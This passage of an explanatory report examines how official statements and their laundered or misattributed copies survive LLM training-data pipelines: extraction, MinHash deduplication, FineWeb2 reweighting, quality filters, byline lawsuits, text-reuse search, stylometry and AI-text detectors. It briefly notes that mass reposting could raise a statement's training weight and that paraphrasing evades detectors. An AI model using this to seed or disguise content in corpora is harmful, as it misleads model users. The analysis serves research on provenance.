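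The effect of blocking on what models learn from is harder to show. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that outlets with high factual ratings supplied 0.46 percent of FineWeb's tokens in 2020 and 0.26 percent in 2025, while the share of strongly partisan sites grew. They don't claim that blocking caused this, and the comparison starts three years before OpenAI announced a crawler that publishers could block. Older crawls also remain in the archive. In FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, more than 20 percent of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that now block Common Crawl from those pages.

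Both studies classify outlets, so neither can show whether copies are replacing originals. Replacement seems likely for a newspaper's own articles, since a crawler that can't fetch an article can still fetch a repost of it. The effect on official statements is probably different. A health agency wants people to read its advice and has little reason to block crawlers, so the archive would usually include version A. But the newspapers that block crawlers are also the ones most likely to have reported the advice carefully, with a sentence that begins "the agency said". The archive would lose those reports and keep versions B, C and D.

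The loss may be smaller for companies that pay. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements while blocking others. An open corpus such as FineWeb has no such agreements.

### From web page to plain text

Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but Penedo and colleagues found that they contained too many menus and too much boilerplate. They instead extracted text from the raw pages with trafilatura, an open-source program. Models trained on that text did better on benchmarks.

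An extractor has to guess which parts of a page are its main content. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) describes an older program, jusText, which splits the page into blocks and classifies each one by its length, its density of links and how many very common words, such as "the" and "of", it contains. A byline looks like boilerplate on all three counts because it is short, often links to the author's other articles, and may contain no common words except "by". An agency's masthead does too, and it may be an image with no text to extract.

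Trafilatura is designed to keep neither too much text nor too little. Penedo and colleagues judged its output by looking at samples and by training models on it. Neither test would necessarily have revealed missing bylines, because a model can do well on a school-style science question without knowing who wrote anything. The choice of program does greatly affect how much text is kept. *FLUX* (2026), which describes another pipeline, reports that trafilatura produced 136.7 billion tokens from 10,000 Common Crawl files, while another program, Resiliparse, produced 279.4 billion from the same files. The fictitious doctor's name could easily be in text that only one of the programs keeps.

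Suppose the extractor keeps only the paragraph with the advice. Version B loses its attribution to the doctor, so it is still laundered but no longer misattributed. Version A is now laundered too, because nothing left in it identifies the agency. Version C loses the reporter's byline but still credits "experts". Version D loses the agency's name but still says that an agency advised two weeks.

Attributions inside a sentence are much more likely to survive extraction, because an extractor selects blocks of text and doesn't edit sentences. If the notice had begun "The National Health Agency advises", every faithful repost would have carried the name into the corpus. A press release that names the company in its first line has this protection, unlike a notice that relies on a masthead.

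FineWeb-Edu keeps each document's exact web address and crawl date, but as metadata outside the text. Before releasing FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues anonymised email addresses. This is a sensible way to protect people's privacy, but the press office's email address at the foot of a notice is sometimes the only place in the text that gives the issuer's domain.

### The lawsuits over missing bylines

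The most detailed public evidence about lost bylines comes from publishers who are suing OpenAI. The Intercept, an American news site, sued in February 2024 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The act forbids people from intentionally removing information such as a work's author, title or copyright notice if they have reason to know that this will enable or conceal copyright infringement.

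Judge Jed Rakoff let this claim against OpenAI proceed. His *Opinion and Order* (Rakoff, 2025) sets out The Intercept's allegations, which he had to accept as true at that stage. Some concern WebText, a corpus of pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI extracted the pages' text with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper. According to The Intercept, Dragnet can't capture authors or titles. Newspaper can, but OpenAI allegedly chose not to use that feature so that the two programs' output would be consistent.

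The Intercept also hired a data scientist to search a public recreation of C4, Google's filtered version of Common Crawl. The search found 2,753 of the site's articles, the vast majority with neither an author nor a title. C4 is not OpenAI's corpus, and The Intercept only alleges that OpenAI used something similar. The finding about C4 itself is credible, though, because C4's filtering rules explain it. According to Penedo and colleagues, C4's builders deleted every line that did not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and headlines and bylines rarely end in one.

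FineWeb's builders tested the same rule and rejected it because it removed around 30 percent of all tokens. A byline that trafilatura doesn't remove is therefore more likely to stay in FineWeb than in C4.

OpenAI does not really deny that names get lost. Its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief that asks the court to decide the case without a trial, says the company's scripts find the useful block of language on a page and keep it. Some author and title information "may not be extracted", "since it is not useful for model training". The company argues that this was a side effect and therefore not intentional removal. It cites an August 2026 ruling in a case against Meta, where the court held that keeping the useful parts of a page and discarding the rest does not prove intent.

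The publishers also argue that if OpenAI had kept the names, ChatGPT would show them when it reproduced an article, so users would know whose work it was. OpenAI replies that the publishers' experts ran no experiment to test this and cited no study suggesting it. That criticism is fair, although OpenAI could run the experiment much more easily than a news site could.

The courts have not settled the question. In April 2025 a judicial panel sent twelve copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft to Judge Stein, according to Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved*. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the publishers were still waiting for his ruling in early November 2026. On 4 December an appeals court revived a similar suit by two other news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet. A lower court had dismissed that suit in 2024, according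 to Patton (2026) in *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*. Raw Story (2026) acknowledges that the decision lets it amend its complaint without ruling on whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

All these suits are about real authors who lost credit for their work. An extractor that drops real reporters' names will drop invented ones just as often, so false bylines may well be rarer in training corpora than on the web.

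### How software recognises a copy

FineWeb's builders removed duplicates with MinHash, a method the computer scientist Andrei Broder described in 1997. It starts by listing every sequence of five consecutive words in a document. The agency's sentence in version A has 21 words, so it contains 17 such sequences. The first is "The agency advises adults over" and the second is "agency advises adults over 60".

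The similarity of two documents X and Y is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of different sequences that occur in either. This is their Jaccard similarity:

$$J(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}$$

Version D changes "eight" to "two". The word "eight" is in five of A's sequences, so D keeps the other 12 and has five new ones. Together, A and D have 22 different sequences and share 12 of them, so their similarity is 12/22, or about 0.55. Version B has the same wording as A, so its similarity is 1. Version C shares the words "over 60 to" with A but no run of five words, so its similarity is 0.

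Comparing every pair among billions of documents this way would take far too long, so MinHash estimates the similarity from a short summary of each document. A hash function turns each sequence into a number that is effectively random but always the same for the same sequence. For each document, the software keeps only the smallest number. A and D contain 22 different sequences between them, and each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two documents have the same minimum only if that sequence is one of the 12 they share, so the chance that their minimums match is 12/22, which is their Jaccard similarity.

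FineWeb's software does this with 112 different hash functions and divides the results into 14 bands of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one band. For documents with similarity s, all eight agree in a given band with probability s⁸, so the chance of a match somewhere is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

| Sentence compared with version A | Shared sequences | Jaccard similarity | Chance of a match |
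|---|---|---|---|
| Version B | 17 of 17 | 1 | 100% |
| Version C | 0 of 28 | 0 | 0% |
| Version D | 12 of 22 | 0.55 | About 10% |

The chance rises steeply with similarity. It is 56 percent at a similarity of 0.7, 77 percent at 0.75 and 98.8 percent at 0.85.

A one-sentence example exaggerates the effect of one changed word, because the software compares whole pages. If the notice were 100 words long, changing a word in the middle would leave 91 shared sequences out of 101. MinHash would then have a more than 99.9 percent chance of treating version D as a duplicate of version A, even though D gives the wrong interval.

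Extra text around a repost has the opposite effect, so MinHash catches clean reposts but mostly misses those inside longer pages. Suppose the agency's notice has 400 words, and the health-tips site copies all of them onto a page with 400 words of its own. The similarity of the two pages is then about 0.5, and the chance of a match is only about 5 percent.

Some builders add a second method for such cases. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a search for identical passages of at least 50 tokens and compares three ways of handling them. One cuts the repeated passage out of the page, and another drops the whole page if too much of it is repeated. The third leaves the passage in place but does not train the model to predict it. Cutting could remove the agency's notice from version B but leave the doctor's name and the site's own health tips that surrounded it.

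### Which copy survives

The software groups matching documents into clusters and keeps one from each. Penedo and colleagues say the choice is random. If A, B and D form a cluster, the agency's page has a one in three chance of being kept, and with 50 faithful reposts it would have a one in 51 chance. To keep the original deliberately, builders would have to know which page it was.

Clusters can also contain documents that don't resemble each other much. If one page matches a second and the second matches a third, all three go into the same cluster, even if the first and third don't match. A notice that changes slightly with each repost can form a long chain, and the software may keep only the last and least accurate copy.

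FineWeb's builders deduplicated each snapshot separately, so a page that stayed online for years can appear in FineWeb many times. They had first tried removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots, which cut the oldest ones by as much as 90 percent but hardly improved the models. When they examined a 2013 snapshot, they found that the tenth of the text that had survived was worse than the text that had been removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords.

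This favours rewritten text. Suppose 20 snapshots contain full-length pages of all four versions. Deduplication keeps only one of A, B and D in each snapshot because they share the notice's wording, so FineWeb would end up with about seven copies of each. It would keep all 20 copies of C, which is reworded and matches nothing else in its snapshot. C, the article with the invented reporter and the unnamed "experts", would therefore outnumber the agency's own page by about three to one.

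### Why FineWeb2 repeats some documents

For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) removed duplicates across all the snapshots, separately for each language. But they recorded the size of each cluster of duplicates and used it to decide how often a model should train on the surviving document, a method they call "rehydration".

The builders treat the number of copies as a clue to quality. Their filters removed an unusually large share of the French documents that occurred only once and of those with the most copies. They removed a smaller share of the documents in between, and most other languages the builders checked showed a similar pattern. It makes sense that people copy pages they find useful, while the most repeated text is often spam or boilerplate. The builders gave a weight of 10 to documents with the copy count that had the lowest removal rate, so a model trains on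 them ten times. Documents with copy counts that had a higher removal rate than the corpus as a whole got a weight of 1, and the rest fell in between. Models trained on the reweighted text generally did better.

If the agency had published its notice in French and a moderate number of sites had reposted it, the one surviving version could therefore appear ten times with its own attribution, because the repeat count depends on all the copies. If the draw happened to leave version B, with its byline intact, the model would train on the fictitious doctor's name ten times and never on the agency's own page.

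FineWeb2 gives the most repeated documents a low weight, so a very large reposting campaign would gain less than a moderate one. Penedo and colleagues describe a 2024 scheme by Tang and colleagues that instead repeats documents with two to five copies three times and those with more than 1,000 copies ten times. Under that scheme, a ministry that got its statement onto more than 1,000 websites would secure the highest weight for it. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, also gives larger clusters more weight, but caps the weight of very large ones, which its builders associate with spam and boilerplate. They let users keep every duplicate, labelled by cluster, so a developer could choose to prefer copies from government websites.

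Cluster size, however, reflects repeated crawling as well as reposting. FineWeb2 combines snapshots from more than ten years, and each time Common Crawl saves a page, the new record can join the same cluster. A notice that nobody copied may have a cluster of 30 because the agency left it online. Repeated crawling seems to be very common. In the English corpus, after deduplication within each snapshot, keeping only one document per web address would have removed another 71.5 percent of the tokens.

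Long-lived official pages may benefit from this. If the agency's page appears in 30 snapshots and versions B and D appear in five each, that page accounts for 30 of the 40 documents in the cluster and has a 75 percent chance of surviving a random draw. The agency would lose this advantage if it took its advice down after a month, as it might well do once its review was over.

### What quality filters reward

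FineWeb's simplest filters remove a page if no more than 12 percent of its lines end in a punctuation mark, if at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, or if at least 10 percent of its characters are in duplicated lines. An official notice written in full sentences should pass easily, whoever's name is on it, but a ministry's table of unemployment figures might be removed.

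FineWeb-Edu uses a stricter filter based on a language model's judgement. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier to imitate the scores, ran it on all of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored at least 3, about 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. They instructed Llama 3 to reward coherent writing and usefulness for schoolteaching, without mentioning a page's author or publisher.

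It is uncertain whether this favours official prose, because Penedo and colleagues did not test it. They did compare the topics in the two corpora, and found that the filter increased the share of text about education and about history, culture and politics, and reduced the share about business, finance and law. That suggests a government's page on the history of vaccination would be more likely to pass the filter than a company's press release or a ministry's regulation. The builders also told Llama 3 to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages, which probably counts against much official writing.

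Several older corpora may have retained more official text. According to Penedo and colleagues' survey of earlier work, web pages for GPT-3's dataset were selected with a classifier trained on WebText, Wikipedia and books, and those for RedPajama with one that separated Wikipedia-level text from random pages. Official statements are closer in style to an encyclopaedia than most of the web, so they ought to score fairly well on such filters. A laundered copy would score equally well because it has the same prose.

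Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results are consistent with filters that score text on its writing, regardless of publisher. They ran FineWeb-Edu's classifier on samples from FineWeb and found that the share of text scoring at least 3 rose from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent afterwards. Over roughly the same period, the share from outlets with high factual ratings fell. But news from those outlets was such a small part of the corpus that the contrast is weak evidence. The classifier is public, so anyone could run a direct test by scoring a few thousand official notices, then scoring them again with an invented doctor's name at the top.

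### When developers reword the text themselves

Some developers now have a language model rephrase web pages before training, to get cleaner or more varied text from the same material. Rephrasing could remove even the attributions that survive extraction. A model told to write clear, encyclopaedic prose might turn "The agency advises adults over 60 to delay the second dose" into "Adults over 60 should delay the second dose", which presents one agency's temporary advice as a general fact.

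How often this happens is an open question. The AI-written propaganda in *Propaganda Forensics* contained few quotations, but a corpus builder could tell a model to keep every attribution, such as "the ministry said". The order of steps also matters. If developers rephrase pages after removing duplicates, the new versions will share few five-word sequences with the agency's notice, so a later search for the notice's wording will miss them, as it misses version C.

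## Tracing a text to its author by wording and style

A researcher who finds version B in a corpus may want to know where its words came from and who wrote them. Text-reuse detection, which finds passages shared between documents, could lead her to the agency's page. Style analysis could at best lead her to the press officer who drafted the notice. Neither method would identify the person who put a doctor's name on version B, because that person wrote only the byline.

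The two methods should give different results for version C, because it derives from the agency's notice but an unknown writer chose nearly all its words.

### Counting shared word sequences

FineWeb's software estimates Jaccard similarity when it removes duplicates. Researchers who look for reused text often calculate cosine similarity instead. They count how often each five-word sequence occurs in a text and treat the counts as a vector, which is a list of numbers with one place for each sequence. If the counts are x₁, x₂ and so on for text X, and y₁, y₂ and so on for text Y, the similarity is:

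$$\cos(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the texts contain the same sequences in the same proportions, and 0 if they share none. Versions A and D have 17 sequences each and share 12, so their cosine is 12/17, or about 0.71. Version C again scores 0. Counting single words would raise C's score to about 0.38, but only because it shares words such as "second", "dose" and "weeks", which any article about the programme would contain.

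Extra text lowers cosine similarity less than Jaccard similarity. If the health-tips site puts a 400-word notice on a page with 400 words of its own, the Jaccard similarity is about 0.5 and the cosine about 0.71. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* searched a training corpus for such media and counted a cosine of 0.2 or more as a match. At that threshold, a page of nearly 10,000 words would match if it included the agency's whole 400-word notice. A 400-word news story that quoted 84 words of the notice in one passage would also match, even if it credited the agency.

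Containment is the share of one text's sequences that also occur in another:

$$C(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X|}$$

Here X is the agency's notice and Y is the suspected page. If a page contains the whole notice, the containment is 1 no matter how much other text surrounds it, even though only about half of the health-tips page comes from the notice. Containment is useful when someone already has an official statement and wants to find copies of it. It works badly for very short statements, because a stock sentence about whom to contact for further information will appear on thousands of unrelated pages.

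### Matching texts by meaning

All these measures miss version C. To find it, a researcher could use an embedding model, a neural network that turns a whole text into a vector of several hundred numbers or more. Developers train the model on pairs of related texts so that related texts get similar vectors. The researcher can then compare any two texts by the cosine similarity of their vectors. The choice of training pairs determines which texts get similar vectors.

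In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on reprinted news. Trained annotators reviewed every front-page article from 973 American newspapers on four days in 1930, 1955 and 1974, and grouped the articles that came from the same original story. At the time, wire services and syndicates supplied more than half of what local papers printed, so the sample contained many reprints.

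The reprints shared less wording than one might expect, because local editors had shortened stories to fit the page and the software that read the scanned newspapers had made mistakes. The average Jaccard similarity between two copies, using five-word sequences, was 0.23, and 19 percent of pairs had no run of ten words in common. Under FineWeb's deduplication settings, a duplicate pair with a similarity of 0.23 would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being detected.

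Silcock and colleagues scored each method by how well its groups agreed with the annotators' groups, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Hashing scored 73.7 and a direct comparison of word sequences scored 75.0. An embedding model they trained on reprinted news scored 91.5, and adding a slower second model that compared likely pairs side by side raised this to 93.7. A general-purpose embedding model, designed to recognise similar meanings, scored only 70, presumably because it grouped copies with separate reports of the same event.

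Silcock and colleagues' other experiment suggests that matching word sequences misses many duplicates even on web pages, which don't have scanning errors. In the roughly 13 million online news articles of C4, the embedding model found 323,913 groups of duplicates and hashing found 30,844. When the researchers checked samples of the groups that only one method had found, 20 percent of the embedding model's were wrong, compared with 44 percent of hashing's. Part of the tenfold gap comes from the strict threshold they set for hashing, because looser settings had produced too many false matches.

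Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. The embedding model took under 12 hours to process 10 million articles on one graphics card, and hashing took under four hours, mostly on an ordinary processor.

The embedding model's mistakes would matter for official statements, however. It tended to falsely match articles that shared a quotation, covered the same story, or updated an earlier report. Ten newspapers that each quoted the agency honestly could therefore look like ten reposts. Version D would probably get almost the same vector as version A, because only one word has changed. The search would find D easily but wouldn't show that its advice was wrong, so somebody would still have to compare the two pages word by word.

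### Paraphrase and translation

Reprinted news mostly keeps its original sentences, but language models can replace all of them. PAN, a workshop series that has run text forensics contests since 2007, has tested the effect of such rewriting.

*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest whose organisers had three language models paraphrase paragraphs from one scientific article and put them in another. A program looking for identical word sequences found 8 percent of the copied text. The best embedding model found 82 percent, but about two fifths of what it flagged was not copied. On older plagiarism data, the word-sequence program found 35 percent of the copied text, and 99 percent of what it flagged was copied. The embedding model found 45 percent, and 71 percent of what it flagged was copied. The organisers say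 the embedding model worked on whole paragraphs, which did not suit the older data.

In those tests, the software already had the source and only had to find the matching passages. The 2026 contest was closer to tracing a web page. Language models merged two to four scientific papers into a new one, and contestants had to find the sources among 100,000 articles. The winning team searched for each sentence separately, using both shared words and embeddings, and combined the rankings. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's ten best guesses included 85 percent of the true sources on average. A standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words found 58 percent, and an embedding model alone found 45 percent.

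So shared vocabulary is still useful even when heavy rewriting has removed the shared word sequences. The organisers think keyword search did well because specialised scientific terms often survive such rewriting. A drug name or a cited section of an act would help in the same way with a ministry's notice, but "Experts advise people over 60 to wait" contains almost no rare words. The organisers also noticed that language models seldom change numbers when they paraphrase. But searching for matching numbers alone found only 17 percent of the sources, and version C omits the most distinctive number in the notice, the 14 reports of fainting.

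These results make the systems look somewhat better than they are, because the organisers chose papers that still had recoverable traces of their sources. Even so, no system found either source of one paper, which was about digital health tools. Its supposed sources were about making videos from stories and about computer vision. The model that generated the paper had apparently not used them, so it is hard to say that anything was copied.

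Researchers have tested translation less directly. Silcock and colleagues searched 90,671 patents in C4 for duplicates. Inventors file the same patent in several countries, so some of these texts were machine translations into English. The embedding model found 2,326 groups of duplicates, and hashing found 339. In a sample of the groups that only the embedding model found, 4 percent were wrong. But the copies being compared were all in English. To trace the Spanish page in the earlier example, a researcher would have to translate it back or use a multilingual embedding model, and neither the patent study nor the PAN contests show how well that works for official statements.

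### Who copied whom

Cosine and Jaccard similarity are symmetric, so they cannot show which text came first. A score of 0.71 between versions A and D could mean that D's publisher copied A, that the agency copied D, or that both adapted a third text. Containment is asymmetric, but it does not establish the order either. When a whole notice appears inside a longer page, the page's owner may have added material, or the agency may have shortened the page.

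News articles often share a source. Two local papers that printed the same Associated Press story in 1955 had not copied each other, and editors at any of about 100 regional bureaus could have altered the story before it reached them. Similarly, Chinese newspapers that print scripted articles each receive the text from higher authorities.

Dates are usually the best evidence of who copied whom. Without timestamps, *Rewrite the News* would have treated the Slovenian agency as the copier in thousands of matches where the agency had published first.

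Web pages rarely have timestamps as reliable as a wire service's. A page's owner can print any date on it, and a crawl date shows only that the page existed by then. If Common Crawl saved the health-tips page on 3 March and the agency's page on 20 March, the agency may still have published first. Archives that save a page repeatedly can narrow down when it was published, if they first saved it early enough. Press offices also send statements to journalists before posting them, so an honest newspaper can publish an official statement before its issuer does.

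A link from the copy to the agency's page is good evidence that the publisher knew of the page. A researcher could look for such a link in Common Crawl's metadata files.

Shared mistakes can also show which copies descend from which, and manuscript scholars have long used them this way. If five other sites repeat version D's mistaken delay of "two weeks", they probably copied D or one of its descendants, because five people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. This method works only when someone has changed the text while copying it, so it can't show the order in which identical copies were made.

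Even if all this evidence agrees, it identifies the earliest known page. The issuer may have published the statement somewhere that no crawler went.

### How software recognises a writer

Authorship attribution infers which of several candidates wrote a text by comparing its style with a sample of each candidate's writing. Software measures the same features in the text and the samples, then picks the candidate whose sample is most similar. Authorship verification judges whether two texts have the same author. It needs a cut-off for "similar enough", which researchers set using pairs of texts whose authors they know. Verification can therefore reject a match, whereas a simple attribution program always picks someone on its list, even if the real author isn't there.

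Traditional features for identifying an author include function words such as "the", "of" and "by", which people use whatever the topic and seldom choose consciously. Short sequences of characters are also useful because they reflect spelling, punctuation and word endings.

The best-known way of comparing function words is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows introduced in 2002. For each of the n most frequent words in a collection, it takes the word's frequency f in a text, subtracts the collection's average μ and divides by the standard deviation σ, which measures how much the frequency usually varies from text to text. It then averages the differences between two texts:

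$$z_i(X) = \frac{f_i(X) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \Delta(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| z_i(X) - z_i(Y) \right|$$

Dividing by the standard deviation prevents very common words from dominating the result. Suppose "the" makes up 6 percent of the words in an average text, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and "of" makes up 3 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. In the disputed text the figures are 7 and 3.5 percent, so both z-scores are 1. In a press officer's samples they are 6.5 and 3.75 percent, which gives z-scores of 0.5 and 1.5 and a Delta of 0.5. In a doctor's samples they are 5 and 2.5 percent, so both z-scores are −1 and Delta is 2, which makes the press officer the better match. Real studies compare the frequencies of a hundred or more different words.

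The agency's sentence is far too short for this. Two of its 21 words (9.5 percent) are "the", and deleting one would reduce the figure to 5 percent.

Newer systems learn the features themselves. *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (Sung, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses LUAR, which trains a language model on writing by many known authors to give similar vectors to texts by the same person and different vectors to texts by different people. Silcock and colleagues' embedding model is trained in a similar way, but on pairs that share a source instead of an author. Style embeddings often work better than counts of function words, but it is harder to tell which features of a text they reflect.

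### Candidates, length and topic

Attribution gets harder as the number of candidates grows. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, a 2026 study of people editing machine-written text, tested style embeddings by comparing an unassisted text with 81 reference texts, one of them by the same writer. The best embedding ranked the right writer first 45 percent of the time, against 1.2 percent by chance, and in the top eight 83 percent of the time. This would help an investigator who could check eight people by other means, but it is a poor basis for an accusation. According to *EDITORS Know Your Style!* (2026), classifiers that use traditional features also get worse quickly as authors are added, and asking a language model to compare the samples becomes expensive, until the samples no longer fit in its context window.

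Attribution is much more accurate with more text. In *The Assistant Erased You* (2026), which includes a test with 20 blog authors, attribution was nearly perfect once the software had several messages by the same person. *Team "better_call_claude"* (2025), a contest entry, warns that a single sentence may not contain enough information to identify its author.

PAN's style analysis contest tests software on documents that the organisers have assembled from several people's writing. For each pair of neighbouring sentences, the software decides whether the author changes between them. This is roughly verification on very short texts, and it could in principle find where the agency's notice begins on the health-tips page. Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2025*, report the results as F1 scores, which combine the share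 of real changes found with the share of predicted changes that were real. A perfect score is 1, and always answering "no change" scores about 0.44.

In 2025, when the software compared individual sentences, the best score was 0.959 for documents that varied in topic and 0.830 for documents that stayed on one topic and had similar styles. A year earlier, when it compared whole paragraphs, the best scores were 0.991 and 0.863. The drop is small considering how much less text the software had to compare.

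The 2025 documents consisted of Reddit comments, and the 2026 contest replaced them with fan fiction, stories that amateurs write about existing characters. Sung and colleagues ran the same kind of combined system on both:

| Documents | Several topics | More uniform topic | One topic, similar styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments (2025 test set) | 0.958 | 0.858 | 0.844 |
| Fan fiction (2026 validation set) | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.769 |

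When documents covered several topics, the system could find every change of author without necessarily learning anything about style. When the topics were more uniform, it did much worse on fan fiction than on Reddit, although it had about ten times as many fan fiction sentences to learn from. Sung and colleagues suspect that systems had learned to spot transition words in the Reddit data. The fan fiction scores may be a little too high, because the researchers adjusted the system's threshold on the same documents they scored.

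Topic can mislead an attribution program in the same way. If a doctor's samples are all about vaccines and a press officer's are all about road repairs, a program that doesn't separate topic from style will attribute the vaccination notice to the doctor, even if the press officer wrote it.

### Why official text is difficult

Sung and colleagues also tested five genres of writing. Their software did worst on instructional documents, with a best score of 0.69, compared with 0.91 for discussions on a science and technology forum. They attribute this to the standardised format and vocabulary of instructions. A notice telling people when to get a second dose is much more like an instruction manual than a forum post.

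A house style is meant to make different writers sound alike. Editors, lawyers and senior officials may then each change a few sentences, so an official statement can have no single author for the software to identify. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that existing test documents don't reflect this, because their creators join different people's sentences, while real co-authors try to hide the joins.

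*Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) avoids some of these problems by using reports by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress. The researchers selected 1,109 reports on American law, each credited to one of 282 analysts, so the subject, audience and formal tone are nearly constant. They had to exclude reports with several authors and those with no named author, which make up about half of the whole collection. Most ministries don't credit their press officers, so an outside researcher could hardly assemble such a collection for them.

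The name on an official text may not identify its writer. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) points out that President Biden signed the American executive order on AI but is unlikely to have written it. Comparing the order with Biden's letters would test whether he drafted it, but he issued it regardless of who did.

Even if a researcher obtains writing by the agency's press officer, it may be ten years old or consist of emails, and people write differently in different settings. *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026) is a benchmark for authorship verification across changes of genre, period and AI use. An institution's style can also change. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that the style of congressional press releases changed measurably and quickly between 2021 and 2025, including a rise in em dashes. Samples from 2021 could therefore mislead someone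 studying a release from 2025, though the study does not show that a machine wrote any particular release.

The doctor named in version B is fictitious, so there is no genuine writing sample to compare it with. Other articles under the same byline could be used instead, but if the site copied each of them from a different place, they will not match version B or one another. The inconsistency would be a reason to doubt the byline, but it wouldn't help trace the text to the agency.

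Style analysis is more promising when one person writes under many names. If 20 supposed reporters each have 30 articles, software can compare all 190 pairs of reporters without knowing who any of them are. Unusually similar styles would suggest a common writer. A strict copy editor could have the same effect on 20 real people, so a researcher should run the same comparison on genuine newspapers. Rewriting every article with a language model would also make the reporters sound alike, but the similarity would not show who used the model.

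### What machine rewriting does to style

Rewriting a text changes its style but keeps most of its meaning, so it hinders attribution by style much more than it hinders embedding-based searches for a source.

For *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) collected news articles, reviews, stories and other texts by people and by six language models. They trained classifiers to choose among seven possible authors, counting all the human writers as one, then had ChatGPT and other programs paraphrase each text up to three times. The best classifier's F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.33 after one ChatGPT paraphrase and to 0.29 after two more. Pegasus, a program that paraphrases one sentence at a time, lowered the score only to 0.55 after one round.

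Many of the classifier's mistakes came from attributing the paraphrased texts to ChatGPT. When the researchers counted ChatGPT as the correct answer, the score fell by only about 7 percent. ChatGPT would be the right answer for someone who wanted to know what produced the wording of version C, but not for someone who wanted to know whose advice it contains.

A classifier that relied on characteristic words scored lowest of four on the original texts (0.61) but highest after one ChatGPT paraphrase (0.35). This fits Tripto and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing changes style more than content. They also say that formal writing was affected less than informal writing, which would be encouraging for tracing official text. Their attribution scores only partly support this, since the score fell from 0.77 to 0.43 for scientific abstracts but from 0.72 to 0.26 for news articles.

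The study treated all people as one author, so it could not measure how well software tells one person from another after rewriting, but *The Assistant Erased You* did. When a language model heavily rewrote the texts, the accuracy of a LUAR model fell by 66.5 percentage points on blog posts and by 52.5 points on emails from the American energy company Enron. Collecting more messages hardly helped, since accuracy levelled off at about 50 percent. Ordinary grammar-correction software lowered accuracy by only 15 points on the blogs, so an agency's press officer might still be recognisable if a reposting site had only corrected her grammar. In one set of texts, heavy rewriting lowered accuracy little because the topic still identified the author. Topic is weak evidence of who wrote an official statement, however, since anyone may write about a vaccination programme.

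### Detectors of machine-written text

Detectors judge whether a person or a language model produced a text. PAN started its contest for them in 2024 as a successor to its authorship verification contests. The best detectors are very accurate under test conditions. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of 24 systems in the 2025 contest had a mean score of 0.989, wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of human texts and missed 1.8 percent of machine-written ones.

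Deliberately disguised texts were harder to detect. The same system missed 42 percent of the texts altered by a paraphrasing program, even though the program left many of them barely readable. Contestants translated texts into another language and back, and the most successful of these fooled the average detector about 60 percent of the time.

The contest included a special set of 22 texts written by people, and the detectors got 20 of them right. One of the two exceptions was an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty, the 1992 agreement that established the European Union. Most detectors gave it some likelihood of being machine-written. The other was a 2025 introduction to language models. A single treaty is little evidence, but official prose is formal and repetitive, so detectors may often mistake it for machine-written text.

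In a second part of the contest, systems had to sort texts into six categories, including human writing that a machine had polished and machine writing that a person had edited. The best F1 score was 0.65. This result is much weaker than the one for the yes-or-no task, but it is more relevant here because official text laundered through a language model belongs in the polished category.

Even a correct result from a detector of machine-generated text would reveal little about attribution. The agency may draft its own notices with a language model, in which case a detector would flag version A and every faithful repost. A detector would be more useful for version C, where a positive result would suggest that the invented reporter's article came from automated rewriting.

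Watermarks could give issuers a more direct way to identify their text. In *Overview of PAN 2026*, Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) announced a contest in which software hides a mark in an existing text and tries to recover it after other programs have altered the wording. The organisers say such a mark could authenticate any type of text, including text written by people. If the agency had marked its notice, a researcher might recognise version B without having the original. But the agency would have to add the mark before publication, and it might not want software to change the wording of its medical advice, even slightly.

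### The methods applied to versions B, C and D

The table assumes that the researcher has version A to compare with the copies. For the style methods, it also assumes that each page is several hundred words long, because none of them would be reliable on a single sentence.

| Method | Version B: exact wording, fictitious doctor | Version C: reworded, fictitious reporter | Version D: one word changed, agency named |
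|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine over five-word sequences | 1 for the sentence alone, lower on a longer page | 0 | 0.71 for the sentence alone |
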